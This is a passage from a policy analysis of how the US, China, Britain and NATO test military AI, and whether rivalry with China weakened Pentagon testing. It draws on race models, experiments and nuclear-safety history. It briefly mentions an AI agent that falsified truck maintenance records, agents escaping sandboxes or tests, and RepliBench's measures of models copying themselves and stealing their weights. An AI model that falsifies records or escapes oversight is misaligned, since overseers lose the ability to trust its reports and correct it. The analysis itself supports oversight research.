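China does have many narrower rules. The industry ministry told reporters in August that the country had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). That number shows activity but not how strict the standards are, since a standard might set the format for labeling training data or require a test for whether an agent can escape its sandbox. China has also issued an AI safety governance framework warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke.

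The incidents of 2026 seem to have influenced how officials present this work. Wang referred to several AI safety incidents around the world and said that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international one, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). He said that no company or country could solve the problem alone and called for joint work on safety standards. The call may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests, since a country whose models helped respond to a foreign failure has a good argument for a larger part in writing the rules.

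None of the reports on the November announcement mentions the military. A life-cycle standard for civilian AI might reach China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) through its suppliers, for example if a drone company used one development process for all its customers. But suppliers might also apply the standard only to their civilian products. American experience is a reason not to assume that civilian rules will carry over, because Congress and the Pentagon wrote separate rules for weapons, office software and intelligence systems.

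### What Chinese military writers worry about

The CSET report describes Chinese military experts who doubted that current AI was reliable, predictable or controllable enough for war. One group warned that people might be unable to control such systems completely. Others discussed friendly fire, civilian deaths and wars that start by mistake. At least one explicitly urged caution in using military AI, though most still favored developing it.

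American testers would recognize the Chinese experts' complaints that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet, that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons. Some experts wanted engineers to test a drone alone and then again as part of a swarm. Several pointed out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its software learns from exercises smaller and less intense than combat. Some even had trouble with the task the warship's software performs, telling military from civilian ships in crowded waters.

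*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them from journals in which PLA researchers publish. It found less concern about larger risks than the earlier study had, and little about escalation or what it called "uncontrolled AI agency," which is close to misalignment risk. The writers did discuss scarce data, enemy tampering, commanders who don't understand AI, and "hallucinations," or false statements that a model presents as true. They also worried that users might overlook a machine's errors because they are so unlike human ones.

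The difference between the two studies' findings could come entirely from their search methods, even if Chinese officers worried just as much about escalation and control in 2025 as in 2022. Bresnick searched a database for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability," which was likely to turn up authors who worry about starting a war. The RAND team relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, where an article on runaway AI would be out of place.

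Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap exists because PLA researchers lack interest, write about sensitive risks only in classified journals, or leave such risks to civilian experts. They could read only an abstract or summary of many articles. Bresnick adds that many of the writers he reviewed had no PLA affiliation, and that people who knew about secret programs would be unlikely to discuss them in public. Chinese military researchers also tend to raise delicate concerns by summarizing foreign scholars, since recommending policy is the party's role. A search for direct warnings would miss some of these concerns.

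Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's own newspaper, and found that contributors expected great advantages from AI but acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by an enemy. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the number of *PLA Daily* articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the number insisting on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153. The second group grew faster, by a factor of 3.4 compared with 2.6, but remained small.

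An officer may insist on human command because machines make mistakes, or because the party wants to control every decision. The Royal Australian Air Force published an argument that connects the PLA's growing reliance on AI with Xi's purges of senior officers and treats both as partly about political control. The argument also points to an accident risk that calling for human command would not fix. If officers under political pressure report what their superiors want to hear, they falsify the data that the military's AI learns from, much as the truck agent falsified the maintenance records.

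### What is known about Chinese military practice

China has had binding rules on testing military equipment since February 10, 2022. Xi Jinping signed them as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) describes the 56 articles as the "fundamental rule" for this work. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that another 49 articles, on military equipment research, took effect on March 1, 2025, and cover quality control, acceptance procedures and safety.

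The PLA has a formal duty to test its equipment, as the Pentagon does. The public summaries don't mention AI or identify which decision must wait for a test or who can waive one. The 2022 regulations took effect while Bresnick's experts were still complaining that standards for intelligent weapons were missing, so the general duty had probably not yet produced specific tests for them.

Evidence about how the PLA uses AI is just as uneven. The RAND team found reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of weapons. Studies of AI in weapons far outnumbered studies of AI in logistics. Unmanned forces appeared in the September 2025 military parade, which shows that the vehicles exist and can drive, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has tested them in conditions such as fog.

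China and the United States have also talked about military AI. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. If the understanding holds, it would limit what AI may decide but would not require either army to test the AI that advises those humans.

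### Britain's rules for defense AI

British documents are much easier to check. The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China "a sophisticated and persistent challenge." It treated AI mainly as something the armed forces needed more of. Its most prominent AI commitment was a "digital targeting web," due in 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can strike targets faster. In the terms used for the American strategies, Britain has given faster fielding both a deadline and funding.

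The Ministry of Defence put its safeguards in another document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) is a set of internal rules, and the first part of this one is a directive that staff must follow. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including testing, and turns the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into duties for the teams that buy, build and use it. Organizations within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how they apply the rules.

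The clearest difference between JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 is that JSP 936 applies to AI across defense, not only in weapons. A British version of the truck agent would fall under JSP 936, and a named senior officer would be responsible for it even if that officer did not catch the agent falsifying its records.

The British rule is weaker than it may sound. It is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry can change it without asking Parliament, much as the Pentagon can rewrite a directive. The senior officer works for an organization that wants to use AI, and Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E. It is unknown how often a British officer has used JSP 936 to delay or reject a system.

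The British government's national risk register covers accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, so it can include a malfunctioning AI system, unlike a list of hostile actors. The 2023 edition described AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse, and gave misinformation as one example. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis, so AI is not on the register's main chart, which ranks sudden emergencies by likelihood and impact. This is reasonable for slow changes, but some AI accidents could be sudden emergencies, such as an agent breaking out of a test over a weekend.

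### Whether a new name changed the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as using AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

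The name change nominally shifted the institute's focus from accidents to deliberate misuse. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, had been among its priorities since 2023. If the change had led the institute to neglect that work, its later output should show it.

Britain's AI Security Institute kept working on misalignment risk after its name changed in February 2025. In April it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, including obtaining money and computing power and stealing its own weights. RepliBench is weak evidence by itself, because researchers had surely started on it before the name changed. The Alignment Project, a research fund the institute launched in July with £15 million from several public and private partners, is better evidence. It supports research on how to keep advanced AI systems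 acting as their developers intend. In December the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute largely kept its work on loss of control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, at least through 2025. It cut its work on bias, which is also a kind of accident risk. A model that wrongly flags one ethnic group as suspicious can cause serious harm in policing or targeting, and the word "security" makes it easier to treat that harm as outside the institute's remit.

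The institute says it receives £66 million a year. The money comes from the civilian science and technology ministry and pays for work on misuse as well as loss of control, so it can't be counted as spending on the reliability of British weapons. The institute studies advanced general models and has no power to stop the Ministry of Defence from fielding one.

Its American counterpart, the center that had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025. The British institute kept publishing on loss of control through the end of 2025, so budgets and output are better guides to priorities than names are.

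### NATO's commitment to shared testing

NATO is an alliance of 32 countries, and most of its forces and weapons belong to the members. It can agree on standards and buy some shared systems, but it can't order the British army to repeat a trial of an AI system. Its 2022 Strategic Concept names Russia as the most significant and direct threat to the allies' security, and doesn't give similar prominence to the risk that the allies' own AI is unreliable.

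NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with six principles that included reliability and "governability," the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. In July 2024 it published a summary of a revised strategy, which aims to speed up the use of AI and protect allies from hostile uses of it. In the revision, NATO also promises an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether the system does what its users need. Software that sorts boats well in clear weather could pass verification if the specification never mentioned fog, but still fail validation because its users need it to work in fog.

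The facilities the strategy points to are test centers affiliated with DIANA, NATO's program for helping start-ups develop military technology. DIANA had already announced a network of more than 180 such centers in March 2024, four months before the revised strategy, so the network did not result from the strategy's promise. The centers are mostly existing laboratories and ranges where companies can try out their products. Companies are not required to use them, so a careless company can choose not to test there.

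NATO also has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with representatives from the member countries. In early 2023 the board started work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it expected to finish that year. It is unknown whether any ally has rejected a system for failing to meet such a standard.

NATO's record on fielding AI is clearer. In March 2025 it signed a contract for a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the family of software that American officers later used in the campaign against Iran. The alliance said the purchase took six months from the statement of requirements and was among the fastest in its history. That June, the allies agreed on a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months at most. NATO has not publicly set a similar deadline for its testing landscape. After the Minab strike, it had a direct interest in learning whether Maven had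 contributed, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon shared its findings with the alliance.

### The four side by side

The clearest contrast is between the American and British rules. Britain also faces Russia as a rival, is allied with the United States against it, and buys from some of the same AI companies. Yet its ministry wrote one set of AI rules for both weapons and office software, and told its organizations to name someone responsible. The United States has a stronger independent tester than Britain and is the only one of the three Western cases with a law on testing. Fear of a rival is compatible with either approach, so it can't explain why the two countries chose differently.

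These bureaucracies differ less in what they set deadlines for. Britain set one for its targeting web, NATO for technology adoption, and the Pentagon for its leading AI projects. China's planners promised safety standards without a public deadline. The June 2026 American memorandum is the exception because it also set deadlines for testing and assurance work.

In the table, "unknown" means that public documents do not settle the point.

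| | Stated ranking | Binding testing duty | Named owner | Published money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2026 strategy puts delay above "imperfect alignment"; June memorandum requires speed and assurance | Yes, by law for major weapons and by directive for autonomous ones; officials may be able to waive the directive | DOT&E for oversight of operational tests; CDAO for the AI assessment framework | $112.4 million requested for DOT&E in 2027; total for AI assurance unknown |
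| China | Civilian AI should be both fast and steady; military ranking unknown | Yes, for military equipment; specific duties for AI unknown | Planning and industry ministries for civilian standards; military owner unknown | Unknown |
| Britain | Russia is the most pressing threat; no direct ranking against AI accidents | Yes, through the ministry's own rules in JSP 936 | Responsible AI Senior Officers | £66 million a year for the civilian AI Security Institute; defense assurance unknown |
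| NATO | Russia is the most direct threat; no direct ranking against AI accidents | None known at alliance level; members set their own | Review board for responsible-AI standards; members for their own weapons | Unknown for AI testing |

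## Testing whether rivalry causes the neglect

Britain's example shows that a state can fear a rival and still write broad safety rules for its own military AI. It doesn't show whether rivalry made American testing weaker. When Pentagon leaders cut the department's testing office, they were also shrinking the workforce, trying to buy weapons faster and talking about an AI race. Any of these could have led to the cut.

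### What would count as evidence of a cause

The January 2026 AI strategy can't have caused the order to cut DOT&E, because the order came first. But officials were talking about a race before they wrote the strategy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, place the idea of a race at the center of the administration's effort to loosen AI rules, which began in President Trump's first weeks in office. The idea therefore came early enough to have influenced the order.

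The reasons officials give are useful but hard to interpret. Hegseth justified the staff cuts by citing redundancy and speed, and the January strategy by describing a race. An official who mainly wants to save money may mention China because it persuades people, while one who worries about China may talk about efficiency.

If rivalry drives the neglect, officials should neglect testing most where they fear the rival most. DOT&E's staffing table provides a rough check. A war with China would probably take place mainly at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks. Yet between May 2025 and January 2026 the land unit lost the largest share of its positions, 74 percent. The air unit lost 57 percent, the naval unit 47 percent, the space and strategic unit 36 percent, and the cyber unit 10 percent. Officials who feared China may have protected the testers they thought they would need against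 it. Five units are too few to prove that explanation, but the pattern doesn't fit a simple claim that rivalry leads officials to neglect testing.

The best test would compare the same Pentagon with and without a rival, and the 1980s and 1990s allow an imperfect version of that comparison. Congress created DOT&E and required live-fire testing in the 1980s, during a large military buildup against the Soviet Union. In the 1990s the United States had no comparable rival, and the Pentagon cut its test staff anyway. In a 2008 report on developmental testing, the Defense Science Board linked the loss of experienced government testers in those years to weapons that later did badly in operational tests.

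Testing can therefore be neglected without a rival and gain support during an intense rivalry. Rivalry could still have contributed to the neglect in 2025, because neglect can have more than one cause.

### Why a named enemy might win the money

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered one explanation, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker presents something as a threat to a group's survival, and if the audience agrees, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. Hegseth's January strategy, with its talk of a race and its waiver board, fits the pattern well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar process in civilian policy, where officials and AI companies use national security to argue for lighter regulation.

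But securitization needs a willing audience, and Congress, which kept DOT&E's 2026 funding close to the previous year's level, was only partly persuaded. The theory also doesn't predict which danger will get priority. A speaker can present uncontrolled AI as a threat to survival too, as the Chinese party journal *Qiushi* did in November 2026.

Theories of bureaucratic politics trace what officials want to the jobs they hold. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, treated government decisions partly as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) described how organizations defend the missions and budgets they consider central. On this view, a program leader who has to show progress every month will want shorter tests whether or not China has a similar program,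 though rivalry gives the leader a good argument for them.

Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer examined a related idea, threat inflation, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009). Leaders inflate a threat when they create more concern about it than a disinterested analysis would justify. To show threat inflation for AI, a researcher would need to compare public statements with the classified estimates available at the time. The January strategy is not an obvious case, because Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead.

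It is also easier to raise money to counter an enemy than to prevent an accident. Thomas Schelling observed in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own," that people will give generously to save one known person but care less about preventing deaths among strangers. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Analysts can name the Chinese laboratories that worry the Pentagon, and weapons companies have a lot to gain from that worry. Fishermen don't know which of them the warship's software may mistake for attackers, so those at risk can't lobby for a trial in fog.

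In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the research institute New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If that is right, testers can also cite China in their funding requests, but they can do so more easily for a new range to test missiles against Chinese defenses than for more people to question the Navy's results. This might help explain why the department requested more money for test technology and less for DOT&E.

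An identifiable enemy draws more attention than the risk of an accident, but the gap narrows after a disaster, when there are identifiable victims. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, partly because rifles had jammed in Vietnam. The theory that identifiable enemies draw attention away from accident risk therefore also predicts brief increases in support for testing after visible failures, though the Minab strike had not produced one at the Pentagon by early December 2026.

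### A race between two teams

Economists and philosophers have also built mathematical models of how competition affects safety. Later researchers often start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
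3. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

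The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both start at a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

One team then considers lowering its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, success is one percentage point less likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

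The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. Neither team is any more likely to win than before, but the risk of disaster is now 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, down from 0.5 with complete safety.

With five teams instead of two, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. The table gives the risk for two teams when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas in the 2013 report.

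| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Information is dangerous in this model because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1.

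These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Several of those assumptions fit the Pentagon badly. The model has one finish line, while the Navy will update its boat-sorting software for years. It treats each competitor as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the arguments between program leaders and testers that are central to other theories. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down.

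The last assumption, that testing only slows a team down, matters a lot. Suppose instead that testing restores half of the score a team loses by doing it, because engineers find faults early and the system performs better. With two teams, full enmity and no information, both would then choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 50 percent to zero. If officials believe that testing only slows development, they will behave like the teams in the original model, even if that belief is wrong.

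### What happens when researchers change the model

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the team with the best score always wins and added a measure of how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when this measure is 1 and a 99 percent chance when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

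This change also alters the advice about secrecy. Emery-Xu and his coauthors found that a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less intensely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down. The paper adds that in this model low risk keeps the race going, while high risk rules it out. For a defense ministry, these results favor gathering good intelligence on a rival's real progress over assuming that the rival is close behind.

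A mistaken assumption about a rival can matter, as it did with the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that American scientists worked in fear of a German bomb, and that some worried until the first test that their own might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

The state that is behind in a competition may take the most risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a capable state trailing a bitter enemy will gamble on a risky technology to catch up, while a state that is far behind or less hostile will wait. The researchers also found that making a technology safer can sometimes tempt states to use more dangerous versions of it. At the Pentagon, a better test method might reduce accidents, or it might lead commanders to use the software for harder tasks.

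Other models change the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. As more companies join, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. The companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to do more harm than good, since a disaster would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

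In the same model, safety can also help a competitor. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, a company that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But a rival has no reason to respond to a promise it can't check, and a military has good reasons to keep its testing secret.

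In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a competitor with a big enough lead can spend what it needs to win and still build a safe system. Helping its weaker rivals catch up would usually make the race more dangerous, because all the competitors would start cutting corners. Someone who accepts this model could favor both export controls on China and more American testing. Hegseth believes the United States is ahead, so on this reasoning he could test more and still expect to win.

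A pause can serve a state's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance that racing safely enough to compete would still end in catastrophe. When both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both prefer to pause. When they are less worried, each may want to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. When they fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower uses the chance to catch up, which is the outcome opponents of a pause fear. Two coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, but readers can check the argument by changing the assumed costs.

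Rules can change the incentives as well. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how regulators, courts and customers can raise the lowest level of safety that AI companies dare to offer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), competitors who ignore safety risk being found out at every step. Inside a government, an independent testing office such as the Pentagon's DOT&E checks for this kind of neglect. If program leaders think DOT&E is unlikely to examine their weapon, they will be more tempted to neglect safety, with or without a rival.

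Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI has no finish line and that its secrets leak quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but say that those depend on factories and know-how that are harder to copy. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre also denied that there was a true arms race, but warned that believing in one could still lead countries to cut corners on testing.

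### What experiments and polls have found

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against another company. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and the company that got furthest won a prize.

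Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything after a win.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, when the two were level and the player had last chosen safely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically weaker.

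These patterns are consistent with a fear of falling behind, but the experiment can't show that rivalry caused the risky choices, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development also paid more in each round regardless of who won, so even someone who ignored the opponent had a reason to choose it. A better test would include people who played alone.

The closest experiment on the framing of US-China competition is an older survey, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reported in 2019. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to groups. One group read that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Two others read warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and one of these warnings appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

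The message about staying ahead changed opinions very little. The plain warning about war reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27 percent, according to GovAI. But everyone in the survey, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about a race. Its questions also covered military investment and cooperation with China, not how long the army should test an agent that repairs its maintenance schedule.

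Polls show that Americans value both leadership in AI and safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance, and 37 percent rated it 10. But when Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which gives no exact percentage.

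People also tend to support safety measures after hearing the case against them. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read arguments from both sides. Afterward, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI programs before they are used to make important decisions about people's lives. Most found the arguments against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including that the treaty could help America's enemies, but 74 percent still favored it. Everyone read both sides, so the survey can't show how much the argument about enemies mattered.

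Two other surveys had similar results. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety, found between 59 and 78 percent support for oversight across eight versions of the question. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between sets of rules with randomly varied features, and on average they preferred safety to innovation.

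If rivalry reduces support for testing, the effect is therefore more likely to come from officials than from voters. No known experiment has tested this effect on officials. A researcher could give program managers the same plan for a sea trial, tell half of them that China is about to field a similar system, and compare how many weeks of testing each group approves.

### Other explanations for the cuts

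Department-wide staff cuts explain only a small part of what happened to DOT&E. The department's target was 5 to 8 percent, and even an 8 percent cut would have removed about 10 of the office's civilian positions, but it lost 81. Officials must have had another reason to single it out.

The officials may simply have disliked independent testers, who find faults in weapons that officials want. That dislike is much older than the rivalry with China. Pentagon leaders opposed the 1983 law that created DOT&E and did not fill the director's job until 1985. James Burton, an Air Force officer, described in *The Pentagon Wars* (1993) how the Army resisted realistic tests of its Bradley fighting vehicle. But those disputes took place during the Cold War, so they don't show how officials would treat testers if there were no rival.

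Acquisition reform is harder to separate from rivalry. If Hegseth wanted faster purchases because of China, rivalry affected testing through reform. If he wanted them because the old process wasted money and time, reform was a separate cause. The Pentagon also lost testers during the reforms of the 1990s, which show that a secretary can want faster purchases without a powerful rival.

The department may also rely on AI companies to test their own models. That could explain why it thought 30 days was enough time to introduce a new commercial model, or why seven jobs in its responsible AI office stayed empty. It can't explain the deep cut to DOT&E's land unit, since AI companies don't test tanks. Replacing military tests with company tests is also risky, because a company's general safety test won't show how its model performs in military conditions, such as on a ship in fog.

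Finally, the department may test AI too little because nobody knows how to do it well. Chinese military experts complain about the same problem, which suggests that it has technical causes and isn't only a product of American politics. The lack of methods probably explains some of the delay in writing AI standards. But it is also a reason to hire more experts, so it doesn't explain why the department removed DOT&E's directorate for emerging technologies.

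Institutional culture may connect several of these explanations. Writing for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce "institutional tolerance for deep evaluation." They do not measure this effect, but if it exists, an official could come to see a tester as an obstacle without ever deciding that accidents are unimportant.

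### What happened with nuclear weapons

During the intense rivalry with the Soviet Union, President Eisenhower accepted a greater risk of accidental war so that American nuclear forces could respond faster. He gave commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. He knew this raised the danger of "something foolish down the chain of command," as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013).

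The United States also came close to disaster by accident. In January 1961, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

Scientists and members of Congress worried about American bombs at bases in Europe, where often only a few guards separated the weapons from allied crews. They pressed for locks, known as permissive action links, that would keep a bomb from working until someone entered the right code. Some officers objected that the locks could fail in a war. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles for decades.

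Protection against accidents took longer. In 1968 the government set a goal that a weapon in an accident should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, then developed a better safety system, in which a "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a unique signal. The system also has a "weak link" that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link.

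The first weapons with this system entered service in 1977. Sandia had warned in 1974 that older bombs were not safe enough, but the military was reluctant to spend money improving them when it could buy new ones. By 1990, when a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress, only about half of the stockpile had the system.

This was a case of crowding out, because money for new weapons delayed repairs to old ones. But the United States still paid for the safety devices while the rivalry continued. This seems to have happened because a group of experts understood the danger, did not work for the commanders who used the weapons, and could take their case to Congress or the president, though the rivalry made their job harder.

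AI testers face some difficulties that the nuclear engineers did not. Everyone agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a failure, and engineers could set a numerical limit on its probability. Testers of an AI agent may first have to work out what counts as failure. The engineers also had years to improve one bomb, while a commercial AI model may be out of date within months.

### The case for putting the rival first

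Some people would say the Pentagon has its priorities right. In a Harvard student debate in early 2026, one side argued that falling behind in technology was the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later (Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*). The argument is strongest when a lead could decide a war, because a country can't easily undo a defeat the way a navy can withdraw and fix faulty software.

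Enemies also look for weaknesses, unlike accidental hazards such as fog. An enemy might study a warship's software and come back in a form that the software can't recognize. Defense ministries are also the only institutions whose main job is to deal with hostile armies. Companies, universities and civilian agencies can work on making AI reliable, but none of them can defend Taiwan or protect a fleet.

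These are good reasons to give a rival first place in a defense strategy, but weaker reasons to cut testing, because an unreliable weapon helps the rival. The other side in the Harvard debate similarly argued that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves. If the warship's software mistakes fishing boats for attackers, the crew may waste missiles or stop trusting its warnings. An enemy that discovers the fault could hide an attack among the fishing boats.

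Past wars give some support to this view. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that American commanders in Vietnam expected electronic sensors to transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple ways around them. After the 1991 Gulf War, government auditors checked the claim that a laser-guided bomb could destroy a target with a single hit. On average, American and allied forces had dropped 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each target they destroyed, so a commander who believed the claim would have sent far too few aircraft.

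How much delay to accept depends on how long a test takes and what it is likely to find. If a rival is about to gain a decisive lead and the test would take a year, officials may be right to field the weapon early. If the test takes four months and the weapon has a serious fault that an enemy could exploit, waiting is the better way to compete. Officials can't know which case they are in without some testing.

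### Did rivalry reduce money, people or authority?

The funding evidence does not show that rivalry has reduced testing as a whole. The department requested much more for test technology in 2027, and competition with China is probably one reason, since much of that money may go to testing very fast missiles. It requested much less for DOT&E, but no official has publicly tied that proposed cut to China. Rivalry may have moved money from independent evaluation to test equipment. The budget doesn't list spending on AI assurance separately, so it is unknown whether rivalry reduced it.

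DOT&E clearly lost staff, but the public evidence doesn't establish why. Hegseth's wish for speed probably played a part. Rivalry may have strengthened that wish, but so may frustration with slow purchasing or dislike of testers. The larger cuts in the land unit also make it unlikely that officials were simply sacrificing testing to compete with China. In the responsible AI office, some of the problems began under the previous administration. Rivalry may have contributed to the staff shortage, but the public evidence can't show that it was the main cause.

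The evidence that rivalry caused the neglect is strongest for testers' authority. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth described a race, listed testing among the obstacles to winning it, and created a board that can waive the department's own testing rules. No document links the reason to the decision as directly for testers' funding or staffing. He might have created such a board anyway as part of his acquisition reforms, but he justified it by the need to move faster than adversaries. Rivalry therefore probably weakened testers' formal authority.

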